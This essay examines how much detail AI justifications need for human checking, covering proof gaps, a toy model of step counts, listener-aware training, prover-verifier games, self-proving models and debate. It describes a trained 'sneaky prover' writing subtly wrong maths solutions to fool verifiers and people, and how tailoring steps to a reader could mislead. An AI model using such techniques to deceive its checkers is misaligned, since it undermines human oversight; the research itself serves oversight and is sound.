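Mathematicians provide closer evidence, because they write arguments for other people to check. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024) draws on 95 interviews, nearly all with journal editors, and more than 100 referee reports and other letters. In Greiffenhagen's account, mathematicians leave out steps deliberately, because a proof that included every detail would be too long for other mathematicians to take in. The accepted advice is to omit whatever is routine.

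New researchers have to learn to fit the detail to the reader. For *Mathematicians Writing for Mathematicians*, Andersen, Johansen and Kragh Sørensen (2021) interviewed a PhD student and his supervisor about a paper the pair had written together. The student knew the subject and presented it well, but his first draft was very detailed. He and his supervisor spent two years revising it, largely to suit its audience.

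The philosopher Don Fallis (2003) sorted the gaps in proofs by what the author had done. Hamami, in *Mathematical Rigor, Proof Gap and the Validity of Mathematical Inference*, sets out his categories:

- In an inferential gap, the argument the author has in mind is not a proof at all.
- In an enthymematic gap, the author has a full argument in mind but does not state all of it.
- In an untraversed gap, the author has not tried to verify directly that every step follows.

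Only the enthymematic gap results from a decision about how much to show. Hamami's definition requires that readers can easily reconstruct the missing steps from knowledge that everyone in the field shares.

A checker who sees only the page can't tell these gaps apart, which is why the rules of the Open Proof Corpus count a skipped step against a model. But if the reader can fill the gap, it hardly matters which kind it is. A pharmacist who multiplies 18 by 15 has checked that line whether or not the model did. So the test depends on what the reader can do, which is easier to find out than what the writer had in mind. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran proposed a similar test for proofs, which he called transferability. It requires that a typical expert be able to become convinced using only the proof and what they already know.

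It is hard to define a gap in a proof without mentioning readers, though such a definition would be simpler. Hamami tries to do this with formal derivations, in which every line follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. If a proof has a gap wherever the author has not written out a formal derivation, then nearly every published proof is full of gaps, including those that mathematicians consider complete. If a gap is instead an inference for which no formal derivation exists, then an author could go from the axioms straight to the prime number theorem, a famous result about how common prime numbers are, without leaving a gap, because a formal derivation of it exists.

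The mathematician Saunders Mac Lane, quoted in *Mathematical Rigor and Proof* (Hamami, 2019), suggested as a compromise that a proof is a sketch with enough detail to make translation into a formal proof routine. However, people who do this translation almost never find it routine, and what counts as routine depends on who is doing it.

The standard also changes over time. Euclid's readers accepted steps that he read off from a diagram, but mathematicians now regard those steps as gaps.

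Mathematicians fit their proofs to their readers, but the results are uneven. Greiffenhagen repeats the mathematician Ralph Boas's remark that when his colleague Bohnenblust called something obvious, it was; when Bochner did, you could work it out in half an hour; and when von Neumann did, a genius could prove it in three months. Serious errors can hide in steps the author considered routine. The editors said that referees rarely find a straightforward mistake and more often come to a passage they can't follow. The authors can often fill the gap, but some have had to withdraw the paper.

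In interviews with seven mathematicians, which Greiffenhagen also describes, Line Edslev Andersen found that referees consider the author's reputation and typically check in detail only what looks surprising or suspicious. The evaluator of QED-Nano's proofs did not trust models in this way.

### How many steps for 45 seconds?

A little mathematics makes the trade-off exact. This is an illustration with invented numbers, not a finding about real readers.

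A justification has n equal steps, and one of them is flawed. The reader has T seconds and gives each step the same share, T/n. Let s be the average time this reader would need to spot the flaw if they kept looking at the flawed step. The chance of catching it is then

P = 1 − exp(−(T/n)/s), where s = a + c(G/n)²

Here a is the time it takes to read a step, whatever its size. G is the total inferential distance from the question to the answer, so each of the n steps covers a distance of G/n. c is higher for readers who find it harder to cross a given distance. Because the distance is squared, a step that covers twice the distance takes four times as much thought.

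P is highest when n × s is lowest, and n × s = an + cG²/n. The first part, the cost of reading, rises with the number of steps, while the second, the cost of filling gaps, falls. The total is lowest where the two are equal, which gives

best n = G × √(c/a)

The table uses T = 45, a = 4 and G = 12, with c = 1 for a novice and c = 0.25 for an expert.

| Steps | Novice's chance of catching the flaw | Expert's chance |
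|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43% | 82% |
| 3 | 53% | 85% |
| 6 | 61% | 78% |
| 24 | 36% | 37% |

The novice does best with six steps and the expert with three. With 24 steps, each step is nearly trivial, but the reader has less than two seconds to spend on it, and expertise hardly helps.

Two assumptions put the best number of steps between the extremes. The first is that every line takes some effort to read. If a were zero, finer steps would always be better, as people who want every step spelled out believe. The second is that a step's difficulty grows faster than its length. If it grew only in proportion, n × s would be an + cG, and a single step would be best. The first assumption is hard to doubt, but the second is a guess.

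The formula for the best number of steps, n, does not include the reader's time, T. A novice with 90 seconds has an 85% chance of catching the flaw but still does best with six steps. This seems to contradict the idea that hurried readers need fewer steps.

With a small change to the assumptions, the best number of steps depends on the reader's time. Suppose readers must spend a seconds reading a step before they can begin to test it, so that only the remaining T/n − a seconds count, and s is just c(G/n)². The best n is now T/(2a), or about 6 steps for 45 seconds and 11 for 90, but it no longer depends on the reader's expertise. So whether a model should adapt more to its reader's knowledge or to their available time depends on how people read.

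The illustration also assumes that readers divide their time equally. Greiffenhagen found that referees seldom read line by line, because they often know which key places to check. Extra lines take less of such readers' time. Real steps also vary in difficulty. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports experiments in which newly defined concepts affected people's performance more than repeated terms did.

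### How a model can represent its reader

Programs that explain formal proofs have long tried to adapt to the reader. *Explainable agency* (Blom, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes one by Horacek that cuts a proof down to its essential arguments, given what the user already knows, and splits the kinds of inference people find hard into smaller steps. The resulting proof has large steps in some places and small ones in others, as a proof fitted to its reader should.

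Blom and colleagues built a system to explain the conclusions of a reasoning program, such as that a certain ship was fishing illegally. The system can apply up to three rules, each removing one type of information from the explanation. They tested the explanations on 123 members of the public and five industry experts. Participants generally preferred the more complex explanations, but the system still had to remove the low-level logic. They gave lower ratings to explanations that included common sense or unnecessary background, and the experts did not need the background knowledge. The ratings measured satisfaction, however, and a reader can be satisfied with an explanation that contains an error.

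Asking a language model to write for a set reading level, such as a twelve-year-old's, is easier, but it mainly changes the vocabulary and sentence length, which aren't the reason a step is hard to check. A young child could read "The trays hold 192 rolls", but the sentence skips the multiplication. The "jumpiness" score in *Learning What to Learn* is closer to what is needed, although its reader is a small language model.

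Developers can also put a reader into the training. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues call their method listener-aware fine-tuning, or LACIE. It uses one model as a speaker and another as a listener:

1. The speaker writes ten answers to each trivia question and expresses its confidence in them. The researchers used 10,000 questions.
2. A program deletes the answer itself from the text, so that the listener has to judge by how the speaker put it. The listener's instructions also tell it to ignore what it knows.
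3. The listener estimates the probability that it would accept the answer. Anything above a threshold, 0.66 for the listener in this study, counts as acceptance.
4. The researchers compare the answers to each question in pairs, using an answer key to see which are correct.

They rank the outcomes as follows, where ">" means "is better than":

(correct, accepted) = (wrong, rejected) > (correct, rejected) > (wrong, accepted)

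The ranking rewards both completeness and soundness, but it penalizes accepting a wrong answer more than rejecting a right one. The speaker then trains on about 14,000 pairs of answers, which makes the better answer in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely.

The table shows how well the listener could tell right answers from wrong ones after training. Each figure is the chance that it was more inclined to accept a randomly chosen right answer than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

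| Speaker | No extra training | Trained for correctness only | LACIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 54% | 58% | 74% |
| Llama3-8B | 57% | 63% | 72% |
| Llama3-70B | 53% | 65% | 80% |

Training for correctness alone helped, but including the listener helped much more. But the same listener judged the answers in both training and this test, so the speakers might have learned its quirks.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested Mistral-7B's answers on people. They recruited five people online to accept or reject answers to 100 new questions, which supposedly came from a teammate in a trivia game. After leaving out questions whose answers people already knew, the researchers had 79 judgments of the original model's answers and 78 of the trained model's. People accepted 32 wrong answers from the original model and 17 from the trained one, while the number of right answers they accepted hardly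 changed, from 31 to 30.

That is a large improvement, though from a small test. Some of it may come from the trained model declining to answer more often. In the larger test with the simulated listener, Mistral-7B gave no answer to 25% of the questions after training, compared with less than 1% before.

LACIE mostly changes how confident an answer sounds, rather than how finely the model breaks down its reasoning. The trained model added details when it was right and hedged more when it was wrong. When asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, it answered December with 100% confidence and gave the reason "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues note that its confident answers often stress how easy the question is. Training has made this appeal to obviousness a somewhat better sign that the answer is right, but it still gives a checker nothing to verify.

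To fit the steps themselves to different readers, developers would need several listeners that know different amounts and use what they know to test the argument. LACIE's listener, by contrast, has to ignore what it knows.

### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Developers can also state in writing how a model should treat its readers. Claude's constitution has some practical effect because Anthropic uses it at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to rank possible responses for training later models.

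In that document, Anthropic asks Claude to value people's ability to understand and correct its dispositions and actions. Claude should also consider who it is probably talking to, since this affects how it ought to behave. It should allow for standards users hold but haven't stated, without assuming too much about what they "really" want, and should ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

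These passages support fitting a response to its reader, but they don't specify how detailed a justification should be. The passage about understanding and correction concerns human oversight of AI in general, not checking a particular answer.

The constitution is an example of writing for a particular reader. Anthropic says in the preface that the main audience is Claude, so the text puts precision ahead of accessibility. It refers people who want a summary to a separate blog post.

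### Where fitting the reader can go wrong

A model often has only a few lines of text from which to judge how much its reader knows. The wording can mislead, because a specialist may ask a question in everyday words and a beginner may paste in technical ones. Teachers have the same problem. Learning & the Brain points out that no exact line separates low prior knowledge from high, and it advises teachers to start with questions that show what their students know. A model could also start by asking its reader such questions.

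In the illustration, moderately misjudging the reader makes little difference. A novice who gets the expert's three steps has a 53% chance of catching the flaw instead of 61%, and an expert who gets the novice's six has a 78% chance instead of 85%. Real novices may do worse, because the formula assumes that anyone can fill any gap between steps given enough time. Someone who has never learned what a derivative is will not work it out in 45 seconds. When the reader's expertise is unknown, it therefore seems safer to include too much detail than too little, which partly supports people who want every step.

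A text may also have several checkers, such as a doctor, a patient and an insurer who all read the same report. A compromise on the level of detail can work if the checkers are not too different. With four steps, the novice in the illustration has a 58% chance and the expert 83%, both within three percentage points of their best.

If the readers differ more in what they know, as a doctor and a patient do, the model could write a version for each. But then they are no longer checking the same argument, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right. The doctor can't catch an error that appears only in the patient's version. When several mathematicians check one proof, each tests it differently according to what they know, so a proof that passes all their checks is more likely to be correct.

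A more serious problem is that knowing the reader also helps a writer who wants to mislead. Suppose a dishonest writer in the illustration can use up to 24 steps. Padding the argument to 24 steps works about equally well on everyone, leaving the novice a 36% chance of catching the flaw and the expert 37%. But a writer who knows the reader is a novice can cut that chance to 26% by putting the whole argument into one step. This would backfire with the expert, who would catch the flaw 68% of the time.

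If LACIE's designers ranked every answer the listener accepted above every one it rejected, training with the same listener would teach the speaker to sound right whether or not it was. LACIE's actual ranking prevents this only because the researchers had an answer key, which is easy to get for trivia questions but not for unsolved problems.

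## The case for letting a weaker checker set the level

To fit a justification to its reader, a developer has to know which gaps that reader can fill. Some researchers would rather have a model learn this through training than fix the number of steps themselves. A strong model, the prover, earns a reward when a weaker model, the verifier, recognises its correct solutions as correct. Over many attempts, the prover learns to write at the level of detail the verifier needs.

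LACIE also trained a model against a simulated listener, but that listener never changed. In a prover-verifier game, the verifier trains too, partly on wrong solutions written to fool it.

Suppose a verifier can add but can't reliably multiply 16 by 12. Its training data contained 16 × 12 = 182 as often as 16 × 12 = 192, so it can't tell which is right and gives a solution with either line a 50% chance of being correct. If the prover spells out the product as 160 + 32 = 192, the verifier can check the sum and might raise its estimate to 90%. The prover then gets a higher reward for splitting the line. If the verifier could multiply, splitting the line would add no reward, and the prover could leave it whole.

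Repeating the facts of the problem wouldn't increase the prover's reward, but it might not reduce it either. A language model doesn't get bored, so a prover that writes for one may learn to write more than a person would want.

### Why the verifier has to move first

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, introduced the game for questions with a yes-or-no answer. The verifier's aim is to answer correctly. The prover's aim is to make the verifier answer "yes", whatever the truth. Training reduces these two losses:

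verifier's loss = −log(probability the verifier gives to the right answer)

prover's loss = −log(probability the verifier gives to "yes")

When the right answer is "yes", both losses fall together and the prover helps. When it is "no", the prover is an opponent.

The result depends on who commits to a strategy first. Suppose the prover commits first, the verifier then chooses its best reply, and half of the right answers are "yes". If the prover's messages carry no information, the verifier can only give "yes" a probability of 50% each time, and the prover's loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If the messages are informative, the verifier might give "yes" a probability of 90% after half of them and 10% after the other half. The prover's average loss is then (0.11 + 2.30)/2, or about 1.20. The prover does worse by being informative, so it learns to send uninformative messages. Anil and colleagues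 call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the propaganda tactic.

If the verifier commits first, it can adopt a rule of accepting only proofs it can check. The prover's best reply is then to supply such a proof whenever one exists. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader has allowed for the follower's best reply, and neither gains by changing. Anil and colleagues prove that when the verifier leads and sees the problems only after choosing its rule, these equilibria are exactly the complete and sound ways of checking.

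The paper compares eight versions of the game, which differ in who moves first and when the problem appears. If the verifier sees the problem before it chooses a rule, it can adopt the rule "always say yes" for a problem whose answer is "yes", and never learn to check anything. If both players choose at the same time, they can get stuck with a verifier that ignores all messages and a prover that sends nothing useful, because neither has a reason to change unless the other does.

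In one experiment, a verifier had to decide which of two colours a small plus sign in an image was. The verifier could process only part of the image, so it relied on the prover to choose which part. After training, the researchers froze the verifier and trained the prover further to fool it. The verifier still rejected every false claim. A second verifier, which had trained with a fully cooperative prover, rejected none, because its training had never required it to check the prover's output.

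Nobody designed the justification that emerged, which was the location of the plus sign. But the tasks were tiny, and the theory describes games that have reached equilibrium. Anil and colleagues warn that a system deployed before it reaches equilibrium could behave unexpectedly.

### A verifier written by hand

A person can also write the verifier as an ordinary program and prove in advance that it is sound. For every question and every prover, however powerful, a sound program accepts a wrong answer with probability at most some small number s. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) call a model "self-proving" if it can usually convince such a program.

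They tested this on the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two others exactly. For 84 and 30 the answer is 6, which the model can justify with the numbers −1 and 3, because 84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6. The verifier checks this sum and checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30. Anything that divides both numbers must also divide the sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 6, and s is zero.

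A small model trained on such proofs gave the right answer 98.8% of the time but proved it only 60.3% of the time. Reinforcement learning raised the second figure to 78.3%. Teaching the model to write out intermediate steps before the two numbers worked better still, with 96.0% of answers proved. The verifier needs only the two numbers, so a simple program can cut the steps before passing the proof on.

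A hand-crafted verifier gives a much stronger guarantee than a trained one can, but each task needs its own verifier, and in these experiments its own model. Hammond and Adam-Day's *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) contrasts hand-crafted verifiers with the learned ones it studies. Nobody knows how to write a program that can check arbitrary arguments in ordinary prose, so developers who want such a verifier have to train it.

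### The game for written solutions

Kirchner and colleagues adapted the game to grade-school maths problems with written solutions. Their prover must write solutions that the verifier accepts, correct ones when it plays the helpful role and wrong ones when it plays the sneaky role.

For a problem x and a solution z, let c(x, z) be 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The verifier gives the solution a score v(x, z) between 0 and 1. The two goals are then:

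- **Completeness:** for every problem x, c(x, h(x)) = 1 and v(x, h(x)) = 1.
- **Soundness:** for every problem x and every prover s in the same family of models, if c(x, s(x)) = 0 then v(x, s(x)) = 0.

Only the final answer counts towards c, so a solution that reaches $60 by bad reasoning counts as correct.

The verifier loses by misjudging solutions from either prover. The prover's reward is r(v, q), where q is 1 if the solution fits the role (right for helpful, wrong for sneaky) and 0 if it doesn't. The reward must meet two conditions:

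1. r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for any scores v₁ and v₂, so fitting the role always pays more than not fitting it.
2. r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂, so among solutions that fit the role, the more convincing one pays more.

Kirchner and colleagues prove that if a prover can be any rule for assigning solutions to problems, completeness and soundness hold exactly when the players are in a Stackelberg equilibrium with the verifier as leader.

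One direction of the proof is short. If the verifier is never wrong and the helpful prover is always right, neither can improve its score. The sneaky prover can't either, because every wrong solution scores 0.

The proof of the other direction starts from an equilibrium. The verifier moved first and could have chosen to judge perfectly, so its loss must be zero. Neither prover can earn more by switching solutions. The helpful prover must therefore get every problem right, since by the first condition it would earn more by switching from a wrong solution to a right one. No wrong solution can score above 0, since the sneaky prover would earn more by switching to it.

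The proof assumes that the verifier could judge perfectly, which is in doubt when the verifier is weak. It also puts no limit on the verifier's strength. A verifier that ignored the reasoning, solved every problem itself and compared the answers would be complete and sound, even if the solutions were gibberish. So the theorem does not explain why solutions should become easier to read. That explanation requires a verifier too weak to solve the problems reliably but strong enough to check a good solution.

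### How the training works

The researchers used models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, and divided the problems so that the prover and verifier never trained on the same ones. Each round goes as follows:

1. The verifier starts afresh and learns to score right solutions above wrong ones. Its examples come from the original model and from the provers of all earlier rounds, and half of them are right.
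2. The prover also starts afresh and learns by reinforcement learning against this verifier, which no longer changes. A prompt tells it which role to play each time.
3. Some of the new prover's solutions join the verifier's examples for the next round.

Only the collection of examples carries over, so each new verifier learns from tricks that worked on the earlier ones.

The prover writes several solutions to the same problem in the same role. The researchers subtract the average of their verifier scores from each one, which gives a centred score V′. The main reward, called signed relative convincingness, is

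- V′ if V′ is above 0 and the solution fits the role;
- −V′ if V′ is above 0 and the solution does not fit the role;
- −1 if V′ is 0 or below.

The table applies this to four solutions with centred scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2.

| Solution | Centred score | Final answer | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | Wrong | −2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | Right | 1 | −1 |
| C | −1 | Right | −1 | −1 |
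| D | −2 | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, A is the worst solution because it is wrong and convincing. C is right but unconvincing, so it earns no more than D, which is wrong and unconvincing. The verifier influences the level of detail because the prover must write a correct solution in a way that the verifier can recognise as right.

This reward breaks the theorem's first condition. The helpful prover would lose only 0.5 for a wrong solution with a centred score of 0.5, but it loses 1 for C. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that meets the condition, which gives the verifier's score for any solution that fits the prover's role and −2 for any that doesn't, but it worked less well. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers soon settled into different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise the style instead of checking the solution. A very small model could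 easily tell the two provers' solutions apart throughout this training, but with the main reward it could do little better than guess by the last round.

The prompt for both roles in this experiment asked for a detailed solution "that explains every step", so the level of detail was partly prescribed. Training then changed how the model wrote its solutions, but the study did not measure how finely they were divided into steps.

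### What people could check in 45 seconds

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained the same model only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible.

The researchers then asked 75 contractors to judge solutions, with a strict limit of 45 seconds per solution and no calculator or scratch paper. The contractors saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions and never learned whether their judgments were correct. After dropping four people who did no better than chance, the researchers had 15,983 judgments.

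People could reliably tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when the original model wrote them. They became slower and less accurate at judging solutions from the model trained only for correctness as its training went on. The decline was greatest on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where a checker is most useful.

People became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions from round to round. By the end, they judged them about as well as the original model's, although the helpful prover solved far more problems. The original model had learned from solutions written by people, among other material, so the game roughly preserved that standard of legibility without raising it. Even so, Kirchner and colleagues were surprised by how well a small model's requirements matched people's.

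The sneaky prover's mistakes became harder to see. An early solution gave 3 × 60 as 150 and 150 − 110 as 33. A later problem asked how much two flatmates would each pay to paint 1,150 square feet, with paint at $50 a gallon and each gallon covering 400 square feet. The sneaky solution was orderly and explained every step, but it gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. This raised the paint needed from three gallons to four, and each flatmate's share from $75 to $100. The error was visible in the written steps, but a hurried reader without a calculator could easily accept it.

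People got worse at judging the sneaky solutions over successive rounds, but this result comes from an earlier pilot with only ten contractors. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so the decline could be due to tiredness rather than subtler errors. Kirchner and colleagues describe the pilot as potentially flawed. Their main study mixed the solutions at random but included none from the sneaky prover.

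The easy problems also limit what the study can show. Most adults could solve them with a little more time, so the contractors did not depend on the justification the way someone checking a research-level proof would. A 45-second limit is a reasonable way to make an easy problem hard to check, but someone in a hurry may need different help from someone who lacks the knowledge.

### How weak the verifier should be

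The game worked when the verifier's initial training used between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 as much computation as the prover's. The study with people used a verifier at the lower end of that range.

A verifier with 1/10,000 of the prover's power made training unstable. One prover's response to a question about a father's age repeatedly said it would introduce "useful notations" and "useful concepts", then gave the answer as 385 dollars. The verifier was probably too weak to check any solution, however detailed, so the prover earned no extra reward for a good one.

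When the verifier was as powerful as the prover, the prover's solutions were accurate but not very legible, and the verifier did not become harder to fool from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier so similar to itself. Another possible reason is that a strong verifier can solve grade-school problems itself, so the prover has little need to explain them.

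Within the range that worked, stronger verifiers were harder to fool. The researchers trained new provers solely to attack the verifiers. After the first round, none fooled a verifier with 1/100 of the prover's power within 8,000 training steps. A verifier with 1/1,000 of the prover's power remained vulnerable to some attacks until four rounds later.

Developers can choose the size of a verifier model, but nobody knows what size would best stand in for a nurse or a judge. Kirchner and colleagues tuned the mix of training examples for only one verifier size, so the smallest and largest verifiers might have done better with other settings.

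### The legibility tax

The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. OpenAI's summary of the study reports that the game produced half the improvement of training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the final accuracy at about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness.

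Some of this may come from how the researchers set up the game. The same network plays both the helpful and the sneaky prover, and its accuracy in the helpful role fell towards the end of each round, possibly because training for the sneaky role interfered. The prover also has to work out the answer in the same text it uses to convince the verifier. A person who had to solve a problem without rough paper would probably make more mistakes too.

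Kirchner and colleagues suggest solving the problem in one text and justifying the answer in another, which would remove this last handicap. They did not test the idea, but Kim and Lee did in February 2026.

### Solving first and translating afterwards

Kim and Lee trained one model, the solver, only to get the right answer. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's working for a verifier. A sneaky translator also sees the right answer, so that it can write a convincing solution that reaches a different one.

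This required changing the definitions. For completeness, Kirchner and colleagues require the prover to get every problem right, while Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept correct solutions, since a model can fail at some problems and still explain the others well. Kim and Lee call a translator "faithful" if it gives the same final answer as the solver. This is far weaker than the usual sense of faithfulness, because the translator can replace all of the solver's reasoning and still pass.

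Let t be the faithful translator's solution and t′ the sneaky one's. Let f be 1 if t has the same final answer as the solver, and let c be 1 if the answer in t′ is right. The translators' objective is the average over all problems of

R = ½ × [r(v(x, t), f) + r(v(x, t′), 1 − c)]

where r meets the same two conditions as before. Kim and Lee prove that the equilibria with the verifier as leader are exactly the cases where the translator is faithful and the system is complete and sound.

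The formula rewards the faithful translator for making the solver's answer convincing, even when that answer is wrong. Kim and Lee acknowledge in their proof that both translators are then trying to trick the verifier, so only the verifier can keep the wrong answer from reaching the user.

The reward the researchers used in practice partly corrects this. The translator writes four versions of each solution, and the researchers rescale the verifier's scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A version earns −2 if it breaks its role or its score is average or lower. Any other version earns its rescaled score, v′, except that a faithful translation of a wrong answer earns −v′. So the translator is penalized for making a wrong answer very convincing. But with four versions, v′ can't exceed about 1.73, so even the most convincing version of a wrong answer earns more than the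 −2 an unconvincing one gets.

Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7b-chat for the solver and translators and the smaller Qwen2-1.5B for the verifier. They also trained an ordinary prover-verifier game for comparison. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 test problems.

| Model | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

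The translator gave the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so translation lost almost no accuracy. But the translator's prompt included the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it, so a translator that copied the answer and wrote nonsense above it would have scored just as well in this table.

The 22.3% may also exaggerate the tax. It is almost 35 points below the solver, compared with the 20 points Kim and Lee attribute to the original study. Kim and Lee say another main cause of the gap could be that the ordinary prover wrote no reasoning before its proof. They also used different models, a different training algorithm and different prompts from Kirchner and colleagues.

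The main question is therefore whether the translations are easier to check, and Kim and Lee did not test them on people. They report that the translations generally became shorter and better structured over the rounds. In the one example they give in full, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total, which is 168. The first translation restates the problem at length, calculates 3 × 42 = 126, and then adds 42 and 126. After eight rounds, the translation calculates 126 and then states that the answer is 168 without showing the addition.

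The translator had been prompted to explain every step and make no logical leaps. Training apparently overrode this, perhaps because the verifier could add the two numbers itself. The sneaky translation from the same round has the same two steps but gives 126 as its answer. A checker can tell the two translations apart only by noticing that the question asks for a total and doing the missing addition.

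Most people can do that, and a short solution may suit them. But the example shows that training with a verifier can lead a model to skip steps as well as add them. One example doesn't establish how often this happened.

Translation may also preserve accuracy but leave some right answers that the verifier can't confirm. Suppose a solver finds a right answer by a route that nobody can put into a form the verifier can check. An ordinary prover has a reason to look for a different route or give a different answer, and may lose accuracy. A translator must keep the solver's answer, so the answer stays right, but the verifier still can't confirm it and the user has no good reason to believe it.

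### Answer keys and human checkers

Both versions of the game need problems with known answers. Without an answer key, the verifier couldn't learn which solutions to accept, and the researchers couldn't tell whether a prover had played its role. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on a wide range of problems with known answers will also write legible solutions to problems without them, but they trained on one set of grade-school problems and did not test this. People most need checkable justifications where there is no answer key, so the case for this view depends heavily on that hope.

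The training also produces a model that is good at deceiving. In Kirchner and colleagues' system, the helpful and sneaky provers are the same network, and the prompt determines which one a user gets. The researchers suggest using the sneaky role to write subtly wrong solutions for training models that criticise other models' work. A developer who released the network would still have to make sure nobody could switch that role on.

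An argument that is easy for a model to check may be hard for a person to check. A small language model may have learned more facts than any one reader, but it can fail at arithmetic that a child could do. A prover that writes for this model will spell out the arithmetic and may leave out a fact that the human reader doesn't know. Developers could train with several verifiers that have different weaknesses, or use people's judgments to choose the verifier.

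Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that most work on verifying models either uses verification for training or assumes that the checker makes no mistakes. In their mathematical model, a person checks an answer over several rounds and may get any check wrong. Writing in September 2026, they cite Kirchner and colleagues' study as evidence that prover-verifier training helps people, but they cite no replication of it. Their simulations used a second language model in place of the person.

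## The case for giving detail on request

Spelling out every step, fitting the detail to the reader and training against a weaker verifier all produce a text that is finished before the checker sees it. People who want detail on request object that the writer can't know in advance what a checker will doubt. Two equally knowledgeable pharmacists may doubt different parts of the same two-line dose calculation. One may wonder whether the child's recorded weight is out of date, and the other whether the pharmacy now stocks a stronger syrup. A text that answered every doubt a pharmacist might have would make the calculation hard to find. A model that can answer questions need only give the two lines and then justify whichever one the reader challenges.

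### Forty claims instead of ten thousand

Giving detail on request reduces a checker's reading by more as the argument grows. Suppose a conclusion rests on ten claims, each of those on ten more, and so on through four levels. The full argument has 10,000 claims at the lowest level and 1,110 above them. A checker who reads the top ten, challenges one, reads the ten beneath it and continues this way to the lowest level reads only 40. A fifth level would make the full text ten times longer but add only ten claims to the checker's reading. Lamport's structured proofs branch in the same way, but their author has to write every branch.

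*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. A model submits a large change to a program, and a reviewer claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The model traces the function step by step on that input. The reviewer objects to one step, which uses a library of ready-made code, and the model cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the company runs a different version from the one documented. A person can settle the dispute by checking which version the company runs, without understanding the rest of the change.

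Reading 40 claims is enough only if the reviewer's challenges lead to the fault. If one claim at the lowest level is false, a reviewer who chooses at random at each level finds it once in 10,000 attempts. A reviewer who picks the right branch 70% of the time at each level finds the fault 24% of the time, and one who picks the right branch 90% of the time finds the fault 66% of the time. Every claim at the end of a wrong branch is true, so the reviewer can't tell a search that missed the fault from a search of a sound argument.

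### Questioning one model

A checker that can't tell which steps are likely to be weak can ask questions at random, as verifiers often do in interactive proofs. The model then can't prepare only the safe parts of its argument. Zhang and colleagues apply this to an organiser checking a model's claim that a conference schedule has no clashes. Before the conversation starts, the organiser lists everything that must hold, such as that Lee's keynote and Lee's panel don't overlap. The organiser then draws an item at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If the list has J items and the schedule has a clash, each correctly performed check has at least a 1/J chance of exposing it, whatever the model answers.

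Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check the person carries out correctly, and c the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly. A false claim then passes with a chance of at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

The evidence for the claim starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄. The checker rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it once the evidence reaches 1/δ, where δ is the maximum allowed probability of accepting a false claim.

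Suppose δ is 5% and a false claim fails at least half of correct checks. A person who gets 99% of checks right needs five passes before accepting a claim, and will accept a true claim at least 95% of the time if the model answers properly. A person who gets 90% of checks right needs six passes, and that minimum falls to 53%. Asking more questions protects against false claims, but gives a careless checker more chances to reject a true one.

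Random questioning works less well for the schedule. If one of 20 items is false, the organiser needs 59 random checks to reach the same 5% chance of missing it, even if the organiser makes no mistakes. Checking the whole list would take 20. Random questioning saves work only when a false conclusion would cause failures in many places.

Most readers would rather ask about whatever looks suspicious than check at random. Zhang and colleagues allow this, but such questions give no guarantee by themselves, because the model's answers may have steered the reader towards them. A round counts as evidence only if it keeps some fixed chance of a random check.

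### Adding an opponent

A second model can also be used to find the weak step. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training models on a zero-sum game in which two of them answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which model said the most true and useful things. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

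"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two debaters discussing where someone should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Neither mentions beaches or winter temperatures. If both debaters always choose their strongest reply, a single line of argument is evidence about all the lines they could have taken. The debate has to continue until neither side has anything to add, because a judge can feel sure too early. Bali seems obviously right until Alice mentions the passport, and her objection then seems decisive until Bob mentions the express service.

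The method works especially well for counting. There are 168 prime numbers below 1,000. Suppose Alice says there are 169. Alice must also say how many lie below 500 and how many above. The true counts are 95 and 73, so at least one of Alice's figures is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that range in half and gives a count for each part, and Bob again picks a wrong one. After about ten rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. In each round, the judge only has to add two figures.

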